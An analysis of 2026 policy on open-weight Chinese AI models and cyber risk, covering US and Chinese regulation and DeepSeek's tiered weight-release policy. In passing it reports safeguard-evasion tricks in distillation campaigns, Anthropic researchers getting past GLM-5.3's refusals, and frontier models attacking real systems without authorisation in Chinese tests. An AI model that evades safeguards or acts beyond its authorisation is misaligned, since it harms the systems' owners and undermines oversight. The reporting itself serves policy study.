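Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argues in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that investigators had traced few serious attacks to GLM-5.3. This counts against predictions of an immediate disaster, because anyone could download the model and testers had shown that it could build exploits. To profit from those exploits, criminals would also need to find victims, avoid arrest and turn stolen data into money.

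But the lack of traced attacks is weaker evidence with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because no developer monitors private copies and victims often can't tell which model helped write the code. GLM-5.3 had also been available for only a few months by December 2026. Lambert's point is a good reason to doubt claims that a catastrophe is in progress, but it is weak evidence about the coming year.

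In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy with payment services, markets for hacking tools and brokers who sell access to networks. He argues that no single difficult task holds this economy back, so criminals have less use for a brilliant exploit-writer than for a competent assistant that can help at every stage without anyone watching. A model like GLM-5.2 could do that even though it was months behind the frontier. If Saxe is right, the size of the capability gap matters less than whether open-weight models are good enough for ordinary crime, and stricter limits on the strongest closed models would do little to prevent such crime.

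Open-weight models also help defenders, who can search their own software for flaws cheaply and without sending private code to another company. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to an article reposted by traeai. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can help people secure their systems, though saying so goes against Anthropic's commercial interest.

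The clearest example of this benefit came after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when a Chinese model helped investigate the attack and so reduced the harm from an American company's accident. The American models' refusals could not stop an attack that had already happened and only slowed the people responding to it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

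A closed developer could have helped in the same way by giving the investigators a version with fewer restrictions. Some companies offer such access, but Foerster told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get than those who work on defence. Investigators also have little time to apply during an incident. The case therefore supports quick access for defenders more than open weights as such, though in July only the open-weight model was available without permission.

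The known benefits, one successful investigation and an unknown number of repaired flaws, are hard to compare with the known harm, a data breach that affected tens of thousands of people and might have happened anyway. The balance could change quickly, because attackers can use a new model's abilities the day they download it, while defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it.

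### What a shorter gap does to a restricted release

A restricted release is supposed to give defenders time. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview before anyone else had a comparable model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI calls this period "preparation time" and expects it to end when an open-weight model catches up.

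As the gap between a restricted release and a comparable open-weight model shrinks, the time defenders can use shrinks faster, because repairs take time. Suppose it takes three months to fix a flaw and get the patch to most users. With a gap of eight months, the middle of UK AISI's range for 2025, flaws found in the first five months would be patched for most users by the time the open-weight model arrived. With a gap of five months, only flaws found in the first two would be. The gap would have fallen by less than 40%, but the useful part by 60%. With a gap of three months, almost no repairs would be finished in time. The three-month repair time is hypothetical, and AI may shorten it, but organisations that are slow to install updates will gain the least from a restricted release.

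Some people conclude that restrictions are no longer very useful. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that limiting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere once such models are free. A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and more into securing computer systems.

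This is a strong argument against restricting a model that an open-weight one has already matched. After GLM-5.3's release, withholding a model of Mythos Preview's level from the public would stop few skilled attackers and would deny a useful tool to defenders who did not want to run a Chinese model. The argument is much weaker for newer closed models that no open-weight model has matched. Restricting those models still delays attackers, and the commentary's recommendation to secure computer systems depends on having that time.

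A shorter gap also reduces the sales a developer loses by restricting a model. A company that lifts its limits once an equivalent open-weight model is available now gives up five months of wider sales instead of eight. But it still has to vet customers and set up controls for each new model, however long the restriction lasts. A company under commercial pressure could decide that a few months of protection no longer justify this work, and release its next model to everyone at once. It could then blame Chinese developers for that decision, even though the release exposed people to a danger that no Chinese model yet posed.

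## Washington's choice in 2026 between a ban and tests

The American government has the same problem as the developers. In 2026 it began to review the strongest American models before release, while Chinese developers kept publishing models that it could not review beforehand or recall. Some officials wanted to discourage or stop American companies from using those models. Anthropic and others preferred that every powerful model be tested for dangerous abilities. By early December the government had done neither. American companies could still use Chinese models, and no federal law required tests.

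| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it asks, and of whom | Does it reach open-weight or Chinese models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order, with a framework in August | American developers may submit top models for review before release | Reportedly not |
| 12 June | Commerce Department action | Anthropic must withdraw two models | No |
| July | Proposed limits on Chinese models | American companies would use them less or not at all | Yes, but not adopted |
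| 8 September | Advisory on distillation | American developers should detect and frustrate copying | Only indirectly |
| 29 September | White House accord | American companies set up safety teams and hire auditors | Some signatories publish open weights, but none is Chinese |
| 20 November | House committees' report | Government and companies should track Chinese models and keep them out of sensitive work | Yes, but only as advice |

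### The June order and the withdrawn models

Under Trump's order of 2 June, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. If a model is capable enough, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

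An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing because he worried the order could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Mitchell (2026) adds in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly taken calls from technology executives and David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser.

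This looks like regulatory chill, because the government had a stricter plan but adopted a weaker one, and the president gave competition as a reason. No particular Chinese release seems to have caused the change, though. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had not come out yet, and the executives had their own reasons to dislike a long review.

The length of a review matters more when rivals are close. UK AISI's estimate of the lead in hacking is four months at the low end. A 90-day delay would use up about three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day delay about a quarter. But if Chinese developers rely on distillation, a delay also slows them down, because they can't copy a model that is not yet on sale.

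Even the weaker order raised the federal standard. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that it closely resembles the Biden requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's rule only required companies to share the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's order lets officials examine the model themselves, though participation is voluntary. The White House nevertheless denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight government overreach, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

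On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary review and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

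Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the withdrawal. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's models. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for cutting one another off. One security researcher worried that restricting American models would leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

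GLM-5.2 was only about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February, so it could not replace the withdrawn models. The withdrawal therefore still kept some abilities from both attackers and defenders. Competition from China may have shortened the withdrawal, but officials do not appear to have given that reason. At about the same time, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive. Axios reports no connection between that change and GLM-5.2.

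### The proposed ban and the industry letter

Kimi K3 turned Washington's attention from American models to Chinese ones. In the week of its release, officials discussed how to make it harder for American companies to use Chinese AI, possibly without an outright ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings among the options. The purchasing limits could also cover private companies that serve the government, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers that had stolen American technology through distillation.

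In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Listing a developer would probably not keep its models out of the United States. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, and anyone can still download the model.

In response to talk of a ban, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but later joined, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control and make it easier to develop safeguards. They also argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. They wanted targeted legal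 and commercial measures against distillation.

Some signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, and Microsoft rents computers to people who run them. Self-interest explains the support of OpenAI and Google less well, since open models compete with their main products. But they may have signed to avoid the criticism that Anthropic attracted by staying out.

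The claim about defenders is the most disputed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Both may be right, because a software company with good engineers can use a free model to find and fix flaws quickly, while a hospital that installs updates once a year gets little from it.

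### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business from free competitors. Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the model is open or whether American businesses use it. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trained in secret for the army. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Open weights can increase these risks, but he argues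 that a ban on business use would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He proposes three measures instead:

- **Chip controls:** the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. Amodei thinks China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips.
- **Action against distillation:** the government should deter large-scale copying, which lets Chinese developers achieve more with the chips they have.
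- **Compulsory tests:** all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He supports proposals that would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

Congress was already considering chip controls. In April, the House Select Committee on China recommended several bills in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China’s History of AI Chip Smuggling*. One would tie the limit on chip exports to what China can produce itself.

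In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions, so chip controls could ease the pressure on American safety standards. But the controls could also increase enmity between the two countries, which would offset some or all of the gain.

Amodei is right that a ban on business use would do little against criminals, but it might protect the businesses themselves. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones, and says several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Amodei does not discuss this danger in his statement.

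He also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions.

Tests also have a weakness if China does not take part. American officials could test a Chinese open-weight model only after its developer published the weights or chose to share them early. If a published model failed, officials could forbid Americans to host or use it, but they could not withdraw it. For Chinese models, compulsory tests would amount to a ban on those that fail, with the limits that Amodei sees in any ban. He accepts that testing would need to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological attacks, because doing so is in its own interest.

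### A review without open models

On 4 August the White House presented the framework for the reviews Trump had ordered in June. The leading American companies agreed to it, but the government did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

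Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the company's staff have limited access to it. These restrictions are a bigger burden for a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one, but they also reduce the risk of an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, it covers the models that developers can still monitor and withdraw, but omits the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. An American company could then avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, although it would give up most of its control over the model and much of its revenue. Some open-weight developers, however, told Nolan they worry that customers might prefer closed models with the government's approval.

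Critics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, thinks the closed process will produce a policy more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's.

Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to test models in public, and she is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would arrange this. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add rules to the bill on containing models during development. His call for a stricter law was prompted by an American accident rather than a Chinese release.

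### The distillation allegations

American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of copying American models since before R1. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. When R1 came out, Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

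More detail followed in February 2026. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of distillation. Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately, so a company has to link many accounts to see the pattern. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries.

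In April, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal US AI technology. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the use of proxy accounts to avoid detection and of tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Kratsios also said the copied models lack the originals' full abilities and the copiers deliberately remove safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

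The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory dated 8 September from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

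The advisory contains mistakes, or at least imprecise dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but neither existed when DeepSeek published R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Their list for Moonshot also includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

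China's embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it directed them.

Chinese developers probably distilled American models on a large scale, because several companies and agencies reported similar methods. But all of them have an interest in the accusation, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind it. How much the copying helped is less certain. Even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model. A small set of good answers can still teach a model a lot late in its training, but trial-and-reward training, which improved both R1-Zero and GLM-5.3, does not require another company's answers. Stopping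 distillation would probably widen the capability gap without preventing Chinese developers from building strong models.

The agencies asked American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the data are less useful. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. The monitoring could also improve safety, since a company that looks for networks of false accounts may find criminals too. In this case, Chinese releases gave the government a reason to ask for tighter control of closed American models.

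Others want to penalise Chinese firms that copy AI models. A draft bill by the Republican Bill Huizenga would have the government identify these firms and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Uren doubts that the government's plans will frighten Chinese developers. As of 20 November, officials had not punished any of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

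### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

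These commitments apply to six companies, none of them Chinese, rather than to a type of model. Meta and Nvidia both publish open-weight models, so an auditor could examine how they decide that a model is safe to publish.

Twelve days after CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, the government asked American companies to do more under the accord. This suggests that Chinese releases do not make strict rules politically impossible. How much more the companies will do depends on the minimum standards and on what the auditors can see. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

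### What the House committees recommended

Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar opened an investigation in April into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites reports that the Chinese share of global AI work grew from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. The investigators questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor uses a model built on a version of Kimi.

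In their report of 20 November, the chairmen compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The comparison is weaker on control, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not need the Chinese developer to keep it working, although it may for the next version.

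The committees made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- building American open-weight models through a national initiative
- setting a standard for recording where models come from, with an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
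- evaluating Chinese models systematically

The proposed bar is much narrower than a general ban. An online shop could still use Qwen, but a federal contractor could not use it for contract work. The chairmen also want to penalize developers that copy American models.

Most of this concerns dependence on China and the safety of American users. It would not stop a criminal from running GLM-5.3 at home, but defenders could learn from evaluations what to expect. Prohibiting sensitive uses would raise standards for AI users without lowering them for developers.

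Two days before the report, Reuters revealed that the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped to discourage such use without restrictions that might anger business or Beijing. Airbnb said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, said it had substantially retrained Qwen to meet its own standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Disclosure alone would not show whether a company had done such work.

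The government would also have to look at its own use of Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that a federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### The case for American open models

If American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and adaptable, the United States could offer open models of its own. Hedlin (2026) argues for this on safety grounds in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He points out that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity and leads in safety research, so it is well placed to find ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models or add safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. It could share these methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

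Hedlin also expects American open models to help negotiations. An American proposal to regulate powerful open-weight models will look like an attempt to cripple Chinese industry if only China has them, but if both countries do, both make comparable sacrifices. He suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and prefer such models for some of its own work. Closed developers could sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

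The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving the leading companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security, including against distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Customers could then plan around American releases, which have so far been occasional.

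The House chairmen are closer to this position than to a general ban. On the day of their report, they asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use those developers' models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill that has passed a House committee would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and assess the risks of foreign ones (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce*).

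American open models would mostly help ordinary users, who would get a safer product at a similar price. Someone planning an attack would still choose the most capable model with the weakest safeguards, and could keep using GLM-5.3. Hedlin's plan reduces misuse only if researchers find safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded and Chinese developers adopt them. Filtering training data is the most promising method so far, but it is less effective against hacking than against biological misuse.

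Cheap American open models would also add to the price pressure on the closed developers that pay for filters and monitoring. Both proposals guard against one form of a race to the bottom by making payment or legal protection depend on safety. If the government relaxed those conditions to catch up with China faster, it would be lowering a standard because of Chinese releases.

### Whether strict rules can last

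Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers can work, but he also told Hall that he questions letting a few companies control the most powerful systems. His doubt about restrictions applies mainly to rules that limit who may use a model, because those rules lose most of their value once an equally capable model is free.

Other rules do not lose their value in this way. An auditor who finds that a company can't contain its own agents, or that a model has alignment problems, has found a real danger regardless of what Z.ai has published. Washington could therefore keep or tighten the accord's requirements while relaxing limits on access to older models, and this would not be a race to the bottom.

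Rules can also fail because companies and politicians are unwilling to accept their drawbacks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Fear of losing America's lead helped cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30, and the one compulsory restriction lasted less than three weeks. Yet federal standards were higher at the end of the year than at the start, even though the capability gap had narrowed and two Chinese releases had alarmed Washington. Officials responded to those releases mainly by proposing measures against Chinese companies and in favour of American open models, rather than by dropping reviews of American models.

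The evidence covers only six months, and most of the new standards are voluntary, so they have not yet burdened companies much. The minimum standards due on 31 January 2027 will provide better evidence if they force a company to delay a product while a free Chinese rival is available. American rules also leave the most important gap open, because only the Chinese government can require a Chinese developer to pass a test before it publishes a model's weights.

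## China's controls on its own open releases

The Chinese government regulates public AI services closely, but its checks mainly cover what chatbots tell Chinese users and probably do not apply to a company that only publishes weights. Developers set the strictest rules on open releases. DeepSeek published the most detailed rules on 3 December 2026, and the document disappeared from its website the next day.

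### What the law requires before a launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers ordinary chatbots.

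A national standards committee, TC260, described the assessment in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or to break up the country
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial offences, such as infringing intellectual property
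- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answer, which matter most in services such as medical advice

The provider writes at least 2,000 questions about these risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

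None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking or biological weapons. The committee advised providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. A model could therefore pass the assessment even if it would be very useful to criminals.

The Interim Measures do not mention weights, and they exempt companies and research bodies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Publishing weights alone therefore probably does not trigger the assessment. A company that runs the model as a public chatbot in China has to go through the assessment, but a Chinese factory that uses the model internally does not, and neither does a user abroad.

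The political checks still influence the models people download, because most of the leading developers also run chatbots in China and train their models to pass those checks. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built into their weights.

### Openness and control in official policy

Xi Jinping promised support for open-source AI in Shanghai in July 2026. The first of his four views on AI development was about openness, but the second called for China to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks some observers misread Xi when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk.

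The phrase about open source is also less specific to model weights than it seems. Officials had already used it in their 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed, to mean open development and technology sharing in general. Xi had already made a version of the demand for both development and security in 2014, and the Interim Measures commit the state to giving the two equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

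Official warnings about the most capable models became more specific in the autumn. On 14 September the standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. The committee also says AI has made cyberattacks more automated and easier to carry out at scale. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of AI agents.

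The framework is guidance, so a company cannot be fined just for ignoring it. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies. A company that departs from it therefore takes some risk.

Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at CAICT, a state research institute, went further in 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026), calling for stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release and for new tests after major updates or when a model gains new tools or permissions. Her institute had repeated earlier experiments and found that some frontier models, under particular test conditions, attacked real systems without authorisation. She cautioned that such incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control, and acknowledged that China's methods for testing dangerous autonomy and for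 monitoring models after release still need work.

A binding rule may follow. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could apply to development and release as well as to public services, which would close the gap in the Interim Measures. But the promise of faster legislation leaves open whether the law will restrict weights and when it will take effect.

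### Why Beijing has not stopped the releases

The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Open models have also brought China considerable benefits. R1 showed that China was not as far behind as many people had thought, probably including many Chinese officials. Companies around the world now build on Qwen, which may make them better disposed towards China. Start-ups gain attention that helps them find investors and staff. Cheap models undercut the American companies that benefit from Washington's chip controls.

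Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act once dissidents can use open models against the Communist Party. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity to get online and again to post on large platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to mobilise people with AI. The strongest models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

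Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could well change officials' minds, but evidently none had by 17 August, when he published his analysis. British and American testers had by then found the hacking abilities of Chinese models well behind the frontier. Outside testers later found that GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits than its predecessor. Chinese banks and power companies have vulnerable software too, so the case for restricting such models is stronger now than when he wrote. Chinese companies nevertheless continued to publish weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on 4 December alongside news that Alibaba had opened another Qwen model.

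Competition may partly explain why no rule exists. If officials want compulsory tests but fear losing the influence that open models bring, China has its own case of regulatory chill. Webster's account makes this plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone in Beijing proposed such a rule and dropped it.

### Z.ai's delay and the companies that followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. The Interim Measures probably did not require this.

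A two-week delay gives testers time to find weaknesses in a model's refusals and the developer time to retrain it, but it is too short to protect everyone else's software. If repairing a flaw and distributing the patch takes three months, the delay covers about a sixth of that time. The delay also did not make the safeguards robust, since Anthropic's researchers got past them in most of their tests.

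Other Chinese companies took similar steps that autumn. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before its release in November. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of open release.

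Such a change stays in the model after download, unlike a filter, but it also makes the model less useful for defence, and a well-equipped attacker may be able to reverse it. Still, at least three large Chinese developers accepted some disadvantage or delay within about four months of one another. That counts against the expectation that price pressure would lower standards among Chinese developers first.

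### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek had previously said, in an explanation of how its models work, that it publicly releases all model weights under the MIT License. In its policy of 3 December, a 12-page summary of internal rules, the company repeated its commitment to open weights but for the first time described models whose weights it would withhold.

The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people on a large scale, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines the last as a situation in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In each area, its evaluators have to answer three questions, which 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists as follows:

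1. What is the model able to do?
2. Is it inclined to do it?
3. Do the safeguards available for this form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

The answer to the third question can differ between a model's online service and its weights, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company therefore approves the two separately. Before it publishes weights, it tests the model with the server's filters switched off. Liu reports that DeepSeek does this for every model it plans to publish, but 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists the test among the extra conditions for the middle tier.

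DeepSeek assigns the model a tier in each area by comparing it with two groups: the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | The model's level in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
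| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. Unlike the tiers, it does not depend on how the model compares with others.

Each area has its own tier, so a mediocre overall score doesn't exempt a model that is excellent at biology from scrutiny. For L2 models, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that remain effective after release, such as filtering the training data and training the model to refuse. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, as 凤凰网科技 reports.

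DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. But the committee that makes the decision includes people whose work depends on releasing models, and no outsider is guaranteed a vote.

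DeepSeek will state in each model's documentation that it has completed the evaluation, summarise the results and explain why it decided to publish. It does not promise to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, and it relies on expert judgment instead of setting numerical limits. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to dispute a claim that a margin was sufficient. Liu doubts more generally whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

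The policy's status is also uncertain. Guancha (观察者网) noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website and used copies readers had saved. DeepSeek may have taken it down to correct, change or abandon it.

### How a rival's release can change the tier

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have published, much like some of the American and European rules. In a hypothetical example, DeepSeek has a model that scores 60 out of 100 for hacking ability, and the best closed model scores 80.

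| Situation | Best open-weight model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 55 | 60 | L2 |
| After a rival publishes a stronger model | 65 | 60 | L1 |

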